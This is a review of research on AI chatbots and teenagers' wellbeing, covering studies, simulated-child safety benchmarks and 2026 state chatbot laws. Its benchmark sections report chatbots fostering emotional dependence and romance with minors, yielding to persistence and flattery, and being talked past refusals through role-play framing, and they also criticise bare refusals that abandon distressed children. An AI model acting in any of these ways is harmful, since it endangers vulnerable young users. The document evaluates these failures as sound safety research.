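The experiment has two important limits. The children read someone else's conversation for a few minutes, so it measured first impressions, not wellbeing. The transparent chatbot also spoke of itself in the third person ("While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting"), a style few people would warm to. A third version, friendly and frank about being a machine, would have shown whether children were put off by the disclosure or by the stiff style.

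Nagata and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which adolescents took more risks when an on-screen character encouraged them and fewer when it discouraged them, so the same influence can also work in a child's favour. They also cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that a single conversation with a flattering AI left adults more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to accept responsibility. Both effects were immediate, and neither experiment shows whether they last.

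### Following the same people over time

A longitudinal study surveys the same people at least twice, so it can test whether chatbot use comes before or after a change in mood. Nagata and colleagues found very few such studies of adolescents. The main one, by Huang and colleagues (2024), followed a large group in China. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Distressed teenagers seemed to turn to AI to escape and to find connection. This is the best direct evidence on the order of events in teenagers, and it favours the view that distress leads to heavy use. However, the study covered AI technology in general and appeared in early 2024, before today's companions, with their long memories and natural voices, were widespread.

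Results among slightly older students are mixed. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a short study that surveyed students three times. Students who felt supported by a chatbot were less lonely at the next survey, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. Support from real people strengthened the good effect and weakened the bad one, so students with more of that support benefited more from the chatbot.

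Two larger studies followed adults for about a year. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* surveyed more than 2,000 people in four Western countries. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The researchers called their analysis exploratory and urged caution, which seems right because the result depended on the measure they used.

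In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. Heavier users at the start tended to remain so a year later, and they came to use chatbots more for company, even if they had not started with that aim. Those who still used chatbots heavily had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person.

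The effects are small. People one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, and its estimated indirect link to lower wellbeing, through later use, was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

A more serious problem with reading this as cause and effect is that Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. They modelled chatbot use as reducing time with friends, but someone who lost friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same figures. Nearly 63% of the original participants also dropped out, mainly because they had left the website used to recruit them. The people who returned had used chatbots less intensively and been less happy at the start than those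 who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but that can correct only for differences they measured.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to compare people who took up companions with people who had similar past posts but did not. Those with companions went on to write more about depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Their writing also became more readable and contained more social language. The matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't account for events people didn't post about, such as a break-up that made someone sad and also led them to take up a companion.

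### Randomised trials of everyday chatbots

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance. The groups should then differ only by luck, so a large enough difference at the end must come from the treatment. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the best-known trial of an everyday chatbot, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, in March 2025. It followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to type or use one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

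Participants in the trial who used ChatGPT most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, as RTTNews (*Teens Feel More Comfortable Talking To AI Than Talking To Real People*) and many other outlets reported. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result is a correlation, with the same weakness as a survey. The randomized comparisons gave modest and mixed results. Voice seemed to protect against loneliness and dependence at first, but that advantage shrank with heavy use. Talking about personal topics slightly raised loneliness but tended to lower dependence, compared with open-ended conversation. Everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, so it could not test whether having a chatbot is better or worse than having none.

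In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to talk to Replika every day for three weeks or, as a comparison, to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

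This is the cleanest test so far of how a companion chatbot affects ordinary people, and it found little effect. With about 90 people in each group, however, it could easily have missed a small one. Three weeks is also short compared with the months that the children in the lawsuits spent talking to chatbots, and people who use Replika because a researcher asks them to may respond differently from teenagers who seek it out. Within the Replika group, those who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with other people.

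### Evidence of benefit

Many young people say that chatbots help them. In November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). Nearly one in five had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and of those, 25.0% found the advice very helpful and 66.7% somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues point out that people may like advice because it flatters them. Only 16.4% of those who had asked for advice had told a trusted adult, and 63.3% had told nobody, so few adults could have noticed bad advice.

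Chatbots may also reach people whom other services don't, such as teenagers on long waiting lists who might otherwise get no help. Judging by the survey figures, about seven in ten of those who sought advice from a chatbot had not talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, though some of them would not have needed to. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites a national survey by Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation in which, among young people with mental health struggles, those who faced barriers to care were the most likely to discuss their concerns with AI.

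Some experiments, mostly with adults, suggest that chatbots can comfort users. Kim and colleagues cite research in which adults felt less lonely after talking to a relational chatbot because they felt heard. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, but these reports deserve the same consideration as reports of harm, which have the same weakness.

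The idea that chatbots help teenagers rehearse conversations is supported mainly by expert opinion and by what teenagers write. The specialists Neugnot-Cerioli consulted thought that AI could help adolescents practise difficult conversations and put worries into words, especially those without an adult they trust. They were more confident about tools with a clear purpose than about open-ended companions. They also worried that a chatbot which always agrees deprives teenagers of the awkwardness and conflict that teach them to get on with people. No trial described here has tested whether practising a conversation with a chatbot helps it go better in real life.

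The strongest evidence of benefit concerns a different sort of product, chatbots built to reduce distress or encourage healthy habits. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 randomised trials of these chatbots, with 29,637 participants. They found that the chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations, meaning that about 64% of the people with a chatbot ended up less distressed than the average person without one. The effects on depression (0.43), stress (0.41) and anxiety (0.37) were similar.

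A newer analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, supports only part of this. It pools trials of chatbots that teach cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people change unhelpful patterns of thinking. Depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations across ten trials, but the effect on anxiety was practically zero across eight. Therapeutic chatbots therefore seem to help with depression, while their effect on anxiety remains doubtful.

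Neither result applies easily to a 14-year-old using Character.AI. Feng and colleagues defined adolescents and young adults as people aged 15 to 39. Many trials compared the chatbot with a waiting list or a leaflet, which tends to make any treatment look more effective. The most consistent results came from chatbots that choose their replies from a prepared stock, so they don't show that a generative companion, which writes new text each time, would help. The evidence on generative chatbots was inconclusive.

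### Why cause is hard to establish

Lonely or depressed teenagers may seek out chatbots, as the Chinese study suggests. Users would then be unhappier than non-users even if chatbots had no effect, or a mildly good one. Chatbots can also harm the same teenagers, for example if someone starts using a companion out of loneliness and then sees friends less because of it. Comparing users with non-users can't separate these effects, and surveying the same people twice separates them only partly.

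A trial can also correctly report no overall effect from a chatbot that badly harms a few of its users. Suppose a chatbot lowers the wellbeing of one teenager in every hundred by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, less than the smallest effect in the Character.AI study. If the same chatbot also raises the wellbeing of ten in every hundred by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average does not change.

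Perlis and colleagues cite a report on more than 3 million conversations, which found that some people with prolonged daily use showed dependence and withdrew socially, while briefer use was associated with better wellbeing. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion and therapeutic chatbots, finds that dependence and loss of human contact to chatbots have been documented in some groups. It also finds that nobody has yet measured how far chatbots cause these problems across a whole population.

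Chatbots also change while researchers are studying them, and the version tested in a year-long study is usually gone by the time the study is published. Zhang and colleagues ran their first survey from September 2024 to September 2025 and their second from August 2025 to May 2026. During that time, Character.AI added safeguards and closed open-ended chat to minors. The researchers had no access to the company's records of changes to its models or moderation, so two people who gave the same survey answers may have used quite different chatbots.

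### Why counts of deaths cannot give a rate of harm

If 10 million teenagers used chatbots and died by suicide at a background rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, about 1,000 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Pew's survey suggests that about a fifth of teenage chatbot users turn to one for emotional support or advice. If that held for those who died, about 200 of the 1,000 would leave behind conversations about their feelings. The number would probably be higher, because distressed teenagers are more likely to have such conversations.

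A list of 20 or 50 deaths after long exchanges with a chatbot therefore can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. If they raised it by 5%, a yearly total of 1,000 deaths would grow by 50, which is within the range of chance variation. If they lowered it by 10%, there would still be 900 deaths, and some of the families would still find painful transcripts. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how many users and how many comparable non-users died, and they would again have to account for existing differences between the two groups.

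The example uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and teenagers who use chatbots may have a higher or lower rate than other teenagers. It does not show that chatbots are harmless, because a real increase could go unnoticed in the total as easily as a real decrease. It also can't establish what a chatbot contributed to a particular child's death, which a court can decide without knowing the rate for everyone else. Individual cases can also reveal faults that engineers should fix regardless of the statistics.

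### What professional bodies advise

The American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on AI and adolescent wellbeing in June 2025. Nagata and colleagues list its ten recommendations. The first two are to ensure healthy boundaries with simulated human relationships and to make AI for adolescents different from AI for adults. The association also calls for accurate health information, limits on harmful and inaccurate content, protection of young people's data and likenesses, support for parents, lessons in AI literacy, and more research funding.

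Its recommendations include encouraging uses of AI that promote healthy development, and it does not call for adolescents to stop using AI. In November 2025, the association issued a second advisory, on chatbots and wellness apps that people use for mental health, and warned that they should not replace care from a qualified professional. Common Sense Media, which is not a professional body, goes further and advises that nobody under 18 should use companion apps.

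The association's position is easier to defend on this evidence. The survey and follow-up studies give reason to worry about emotional reliance among a minority of users, but little reason to worry about a teenager who uses a chatbot to revise chemistry. Nagata and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they suggest that paediatricians ask young patients why they use AI and how much they depend on it, as well as how often they use it.

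Less evidence supports advice on protective features. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had evaluated few of the protections they proposed. Those evaluations often measured how well the technology performed rather than whether fewer young people came to harm.

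## How chatbots behave when tested with simulated children

Testers can't ethically leave a suicidal 14-year-old alone with a chatbot, so they invent a child, send the chatbot messages that child might write, and score the replies. These tests can show how products differ and where they fail, but not how a reply would affect a real child.

### How a test is made

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations for *SAFE-Teen*, a test they published in November. Twelve clinicians who had treated adolescents first wrote 106 scenarios, each giving the teenager's age and history, the help available, an opening message, facts to reveal later and what a safe reply should include. A second clinician checked that each scenario sounded realistic.

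The child's messages can follow a fixed script, which makes chatbots easy to compare because each receives the same words, but a scripted child can't react to the replies. Mock and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, play the teenager. It replied to the chatbot in short, casual texts, and the scenario set when it should reveal each fact. A model in this role can drift out of character. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), which tested Replika in 1,674 simulated dialogues, used a program to check each message against the persona's voice before sending it.

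Chatbots don't give the same reply every time, so testers run many conversations. Mock and colleagues also copied conversations partway through and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager might accept a suggestion to tell a parent in one copy and decline it in another. The copies are identical up to that point, so a consistent difference afterwards should come from the teenager's answer. This turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions of up to 20 exchanges each. The team ran them on 18 chatbot configurations, with and without a prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the model to put safety first.

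Clinicians can't read 32,555 conversations, so a model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored them against 22 criteria. For each criterion that applied, it rated the chatbot's handling as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the chatbots being tested, so it scored its own answers.

To check Sonnet's judgments, ten clinicians scored 30 of the conversations, with three clinicians on each. Sonnet agreed with the majority on 91% of decisions, but most of those were that a criterion didn't apply. Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure, corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.63 between Sonnet and the clinicians' majority, and 0.55 among the clinicians themselves. Sonnet was about as consistent as the clinicians, but they often disagreed about what a safe reply was, so a gap of two or three points between chatbots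 on such a test means little.

### Companions against general-purpose chatbots

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two kinds of product. One researcher posed as an adolescent and described three emergencies (suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use) to each of 25 popular chatbots. Two paediatricians scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written which replies. The team finished its analysis in July 2025.

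General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately in 83% of their conversations, compared with 22% for companions. The general-purpose chatbots recognised the need for further care in 90% of conversations and named a specific resource in 73%, compared with 40% and 11% for companions. The study included 30 conversations with general-purpose chatbots and 45 with companions, which is too few to rank individual apps, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be due to chance.

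Nine of the 15 companions set a minimum age of 18, but only five had any procedure for checking age, and Brewster and colleagues counted typing in a date of birth as such a procedure. With so little checking, the age limits would be a weak defence for makers who said that they never meant their companions for children.

Their article gives no model versions, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The closest thing to a retest is KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, from July 2026. KORA, a project that publishes free child-safety tests, had a model play children aged 10 to 17 in 1,144 conversations with 11 apps. A second model graded 47% of them as failing. Seven of the apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Character.AI promised a lonely 10-year-old "No judging, no leaving, ever" and said her secret was safe.

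Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors eight months earlier. But KORA used each app's default settings and set up a child's profile only where sign-up required one, so the app may have treated the simulated child as an adult. A real child who gave a false age would presumably get similar replies. KORA ran only four conversations per risk on each app, so its scores for individual risks on each app are rough.

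Therapy apps have also done badly. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) presented ten therapy and companion bots with the harmful plans of three fictional teenagers. One of them, a girl, wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and according to Zuromski and colleagues, 30% of the bots supported her, apparently without recognising a reference to suicide. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) was based on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. It rated one of the most popular an unacceptable risk but identified a safer design.

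### How newer models score

Most benchmarks test the models behind the apps. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, published by Herlin in spring 2026, reports KORA's results. On average, the 32 models failed in nearly half of the scenarios. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's. Newer models weren't always safer. OpenAI's score rose nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2.

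SAFE-Teen covers a later generation of models. Without the prompt about the user's age, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14% of the applicable criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 32%, Grok 4.7 failed 43% and Gemini 4 Argon failed 61%. With the prompt, the figures were 10%, 14%, 20% and 31%, in the same order. OpenAI's model did better than Anthropic's, the reverse of KORA's ranking a few months earlier, so a single ranking isn't a sound basis for parents to choose a chatbot. These scores don't apply to the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released.

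The prompt helped much more with some failures than with others, as the pooled failure rates from Mock and colleagues show:

| Criterion | No added prompt | Prompt about the user's age |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual relationship with the user | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
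| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not checking intent and injury after self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The scoring is deliberately strict, because a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario. When Mock and colleagues compared conversations in which the teenager accepted or declined help, the failure rates without the prompt were only 20% and 24%. But the improvement on emotional dependence is smaller than it looks, because many replies moved from a fail to a partial pass. Full passes rose only from about 4% to about 18%.

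More computing also reduced failures. Without the prompt, one model, Muse Spark 1.3, failed 40% of criteria at its minimal reasoning setting and 29% at its extra-high setting. Free versions may run at lower settings, which would make them less safe for the children who use them.

*CAREBench* (2026) covers both children who use chatbots and people who use chatbots to harm children. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) has 715 single-message items and 100 longer conversations for Chinese teenagers, and reports the results separately. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots using accounts for 13-year-olds. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks.

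### The retest of ChatGPT for Teens

Tests of a bare model leave out the safeguards that operators add. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares ChatGPT before and after the launch. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

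After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made. It did refuse explicit sexual role-play, which was one of the protections OpenAI had advertised. Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

The testers also opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent's, and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. After reviewing a draft, OpenAI said accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and added this to a help page. Some test accounts had been linked for longer than that, so the delay doesn't explain every missing alert.

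OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The objection has some merit, because an account that sends hundreds of crisis prompts over several weeks looks unlike any teenager's, and a system that uses account history could respond to it oddly. But on the new accounts, explicit disclosures began in the first few messages, when most parents would expect an alert.

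Common Sense Media acknowledges other weaknesses in the comparison. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings might not explain the differences. The testers also did not calculate how closely their raters agreed. The institute that ran the assessment takes money from the industry. Common Sense Media lists the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, among its funders, and says the institute alone is responsible for its evaluations.

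### Why long conversations go wrong

According to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI (then running on Llama 4) responded much worse to warning signs that emerged gradually than to a single explicit message. The testers worked with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab and posed as teenagers with various mental health conditions. When one message stated plainly that the user wanted to die, the chatbots generally gave crisis resources and encouraged the user to tell an adult. But when a user on a teen account showed growing signs of psychosis, Gemini responded with enthusiasm and called the user's supposed power to see the future "a unique and profound ability".

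Several measurements, including the OpenAI test results cited in the Raine complaint, suggest that chatbots can become less safe as a conversation continues. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study in which unsafe content increased from turn to turn. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) found that a model's safe behaviour can weaken as a child keeps asking follow-up questions.

Some of this decline occurs simply because longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to make an error. A chatbot with a constant 3% chance of a serious error in each reply would make at least one in 46% of 20-reply conversations. SAFE-Teen largely avoids this problem by comparing copies of the same conversation. When the simulated teenager pushed back on a limit instead of accepting it, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 11.8 on diagnosing mental illness and 9.7 on medication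 advice. With the prompt about age, the rises were 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points.

In one of these conversations, a simulated 14-year-old asked GPT-5.6 Luna to say "I love you". The chatbot explained that it had no feelings and couldn't honestly say it. A few messages later it offered the words in a pretend voice, and at the seventh request it typed them without explanation.

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which helps a persistent user get their way. Meta AI suggested to a Common Sense Media tester that they might have an eating disorder, then dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write out before they reply. When a model noted a risk but skipped or delayed a necessary step, the stated reason was almost always that the teenager had refused help. A tactful adult might also back off briefly, but would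 probably return to the subject.

Warning signs can also be spread across a long conversation. A lost friendship in one message and a possession given away ten messages later may each seem minor, so the chatbot has to connect them. Models often notice a detail without treating it as a danger. At the start of the SAFE-Teen conversations, the models' written reasoning treated clinician-flagged details as a safety concern in 69% of cases and only mentioned them in 30%.

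Role-play and other reframing can get a chatbot to answer a request it has refused. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. When ChatGPT refused a question, the testers said the answer was for a presentation or a friend, and ChatGPT then often answered. Zuromski and colleagues put the share of harmful responses at 44%. Newser's *Watchdog Slams 'Ineffective' ChatGPT Guardrails for Teens* reports that OpenAI did not directly address the findings but said that conversations can start out harmless and "shift into more sensitive territory".

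Memory could make a chatbot safer or less safe. A chatbot with a record of what a child disclosed last week has more reason to respond with concern today, and Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 used information about a teenager's age to adjust its advice. But memory also means that each new conversation starts with intimacy already established. These tests don't isolate the effect of memory.

A decline isn't inevitable. In the 2025 assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better than the other chatbots at connecting scattered symptoms, and it grew more insistent as a tester played those symptoms down. Anthropic, though, doesn't offer Claude to under-18s. But even SAFE-Teen's conversations stop at 20 exchanges, far fewer than Adam Raine allegedly had with ChatGPT on the day he used it most. By the end of 2026, apgard, which also publishes youth-safety tests, plans to release a benchmark that tracks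 signs of risk over time.

### Whether simulated children write like real ones

None of the youth tests that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed used real conversations between young people and chatbots. Adults wrote the messages or told a model how to write them. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) argues that the prompts in some benchmarks read more like an adult trying to outwit a model than a child in trouble.

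Mock and colleagues had four clinicians check how realistic their simulated teenager was. The clinicians, who weren't told which model had written which conversation, rated GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. But clinicians mostly know how teenagers talk to clinicians, and teenagers may write quite differently to a chatbot late at night. No adolescents checked the messages.

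If a chatbot in SAFE-Teen never asked about something the simulated teenager was holding back, the simulator brought it up later anyway. A real child might never mention it, so the test may be too easy in this respect. It may be too hard in another respect, because few children would ask for the same three words seven times. Comparisons between chatbots should be more reliable than the absolute failure rates, since every chatbot is tested with the same simulator.

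Herlin asks operators, who hold the records of real conversations, to share anonymised data with researchers. This would show how children actually disclose distress and how far the simulations differ from real conversations.

### When a refusal leaves a child worse off

Many benchmarks count a refusal as a safe answer. In July and August 2025, Cha and colleagues examined this assumption with 19 people who work with vulnerable children, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each person saw two or three invented messages from children facing problems such as abuse, bullying or an eating disorder, with two real chatbot replies to each.

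Several of the practitioners thought a bare refusal could do harm. One called it dismissive. Another described a child who has always been told they have nobody to rely on, finally asks for help, gets none, and concludes that asking is pointless. Chatbots can also refuse questions that carry no risk. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which many chatbots declined to answer "What is suicide?"

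The practitioners objected when a chatbot gave dangerous information to a child whose message hinted at suicide, and when a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner and the chatbot supplied them without remarking on the ages. Their comments suggest that they would prefer a reply that withholds dangerous information, recognises what is wrong, asks a question and directs the child to a person who can help.

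Even that advice can fail or do harm. "Talk to your parents" is dangerous if a parent is the threat. One practitioner said that a child who doesn't regard a relationship as abusive won't call a sexual assault hotline, and that telling children school staff must report abuse, though true, could scare them into silence. Some of the experts wanted chatbots to suggest local services, while others worried about a chatbot asking a child where they live.

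In KORA's test, Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line that had stopped working in 2023. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* describes a related fault in two chatbots, which answered questions about weight and eating with lists of advice and didn't ask about the teenager's situation. A test that only checks whether a chatbot gives a hotline number would miss these faults.

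The interviews can't show how often chatbots refuse, because Cha and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of replies that differed. They also used single exchanges, so the chatbots had no chance to follow up. Still, the interviews are a good reason to score both what a reply offers the child and what it leaves out. SAFE-Teen does this with separate criteria for giving harmful help and for failing to respond to danger.

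### Scoring well without becoming safer

A public benchmark gives developers specific problems to fix. KORA describes a developer that switched model providers partly because of the benchmark's results, then rewrote its instructions to the model and retested them. This is sensible, but a developer who reruns the same test until the score rises may be fitting the product to that test's scenarios, simulated child and judge. A second benchmark is less useful for detecting this if it shares these parts, and apgard built its mental wellbeing benchmark on KORA's tool.

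*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* used its benchmark to train a model called KIDLlama. People who compared KIDLlama's replies with those of a strong existing model liked KIDLlama's about as much or more. This is better evidence of improvement than a higher score on the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the replies protect children.

SAFE-Teen's prompt told models to avoid romance and emotional dependence, and failures on both fell steeply. It also told them to send teenagers in immediate danger to emergency help, but the models missed indirect signs of suicide risk as often as before. An operator tested mainly on romance and dependence could therefore report a large improvement even if its chatbot still overlooks children who only hint at suicide.

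According to Zuromski and colleagues, some older benchmarks no longer distinguish between models because the latest models all get nearly perfect marks. Testers can slow this by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly. Mock and colleagues published their criteria and prompts but withheld the full scenarios, because some contain disclosures of abuse or requests for suicide methods.

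## Which chatbots are covered and how a company learns a user's age

A chatbot law covers only the products that fit its definition. Most duties towards minors also depend on whether the operator knows, or has to find out, which users are minors. The 2026 laws in California, Colorado and New York differ on both points. All three take effect on 1 January 2027, though most of California's protections start on 1 July.

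### Three kinds of definition

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. Adam's Law uses the definition in SB 243, the state's 2025 law, which covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that this definition includes systems not designed for companionship, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

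Most of the states that legislated in 2026 define covered chatbots by their design instead. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), their laws generally cover systems designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship by remembering the user and continuing to discuss the user's personal life or emotions. Several states cover a chatbot only if it also asks emotional or personal questions that the user didn't invite.

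New York and Colorado both define covered chatbots to include almost any open-ended conversational system, before exemptions. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), known as S9051B, covers generative AI with a natural language interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The act calls such a system a "covered AI companion", a misleading name because the system needs no companion features. The January draft used the term "advanced chatbot" with practically the same definition. Colorado's HB26-1263 applies to publicly accessible systems that primarily simulate human conversation, according to the summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Colorado's definition is nearly as broad as New York's, but its list of exemptions is much longer.

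Four products show how much the choice matters. Some of the answers below are predictions, since no court has ruled on these definitions.

| Product | California | Design-based laws | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Covered | Disputable | Covered | Covered, if sold on its own |
| Homework tutor | Covered if it can also act as a friend | Probably not covered | Covered | Exempt if its subject or purpose is narrow enough |
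| Game character | Exempt if it keeps to the game | Usually exempt | Covered | Exempt if it keeps to the game |
| Talking toy | Covered if it builds a relationship | Covered if designed as a friend | Covered | Probably covered |

General-purpose assistants matter most, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than any dedicated companion. Under a law that defines covered chatbots by their design, OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT as a tool. A family's lawyers would reply that memory and a human-like manner are design choices too. The rule about uninvited questions would cause more argument. If a user asks for help with chemistry and the chatbot ends its answer by asking whether she is nervous about the test, it's hard to say whether she prompted the question. In California, an operator can't avoid coverage by pointing to its marketing. It might claim that a version with memory switched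 off can't sustain a relationship, but this looks weak, because under Adam's Law covered chatbots have memory switched off by default for children.

Homework tutors are harder to classify. California's definition probably includes a tutor that remembers a pupil's name, jokes with her and will talk about a quarrel at lunch, but probably not one that covers only algebra and forgets her after each session. California exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use, but has no matching exemption for schools.

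New York's law has no exemption for education. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill, argued that students from poorer households would lose most if companies withdrew AI tools that replace a private tutor. The law bans only certain features for minors, but one of them is output implying a professional or authority role, which an AI tutor could easily have. The attorney general's rules should therefore address the objection.

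SB 243 exempts a game character only if it can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or topics unrelated to the game. An innkeeper who can only talk about swords and ale is exempt, but one who can ask about the player's school is not. New York has no exemption for games, so it covers both.

California exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to stir the user's emotions. A talking teddy bear that greets a six-year-old by name and remembers her birthday does both, so the exemption doesn't cover it. New York's definition expressly includes systems that work through sound.

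### What the exemptions leave out

MultiState lists the usual exemptions as customer service and shopping tools, business and research software, internal company systems, developer tools, virtual assistants, and AI features inside games or other software. New York exempts only customer service, internal business use, and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance. To be exempt, a customer service, efficiency or research tool must also be unable to answer on other topics, so an office assistant that will also discuss a break-up is covered.

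The April version of Colorado's bill, *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), had eleven exemptions, including one for theme parks. Another exempted tools that were limited to a "narrow and discrete topic" and could not produce sexually explicit output or "maintain dialogue" about suicide or self-harm. In July the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, asked the state to clarify what counts as a narrow and discrete topic. The phrase surely includes algebra but may not include "schoolwork".

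The condition about suicide could also lead a company to keep its tutor exempt by making it change the subject whenever a child mentions self-harm. That is close to the bare refusal that child-welfare practitioners criticised in the study by Cha and colleagues. A tutor could still give a crisis number without maintaining a dialogue, but the act would not require an exempt company to make it do so.

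In May a Colorado Senate committee amended the bill's exemptions. It changed "maintain" to "encourage" in the exemption for voice assistants, so that an assistant could talk about suicide and stay exempt as long as it didn't encourage the conversation. The committee also widened the exemption for school tools and added one for chatbot features inside other software, provided the features are neither designed for emotional companionship nor part of a social media platform. The full Senate amended the bill again three days later.

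There is a reasonable case for exempting features inside other software, because otherwise the maker of a spreadsheet with a help button might have to estimate every user's age. But many children meet chatbots inside other products. Snapchat's My AI would remain covered under the committee's wording because Snapchat is a social media platform. It is less clear whether Gemini would be covered inside Google's search engine and email, because the amendment exempts only a feature or program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". If those words describe the feature, the exemption does very little, but if they describe the surrounding program, it could exempt a full chatbot inside an email service.

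### Google and the drafting of the bills

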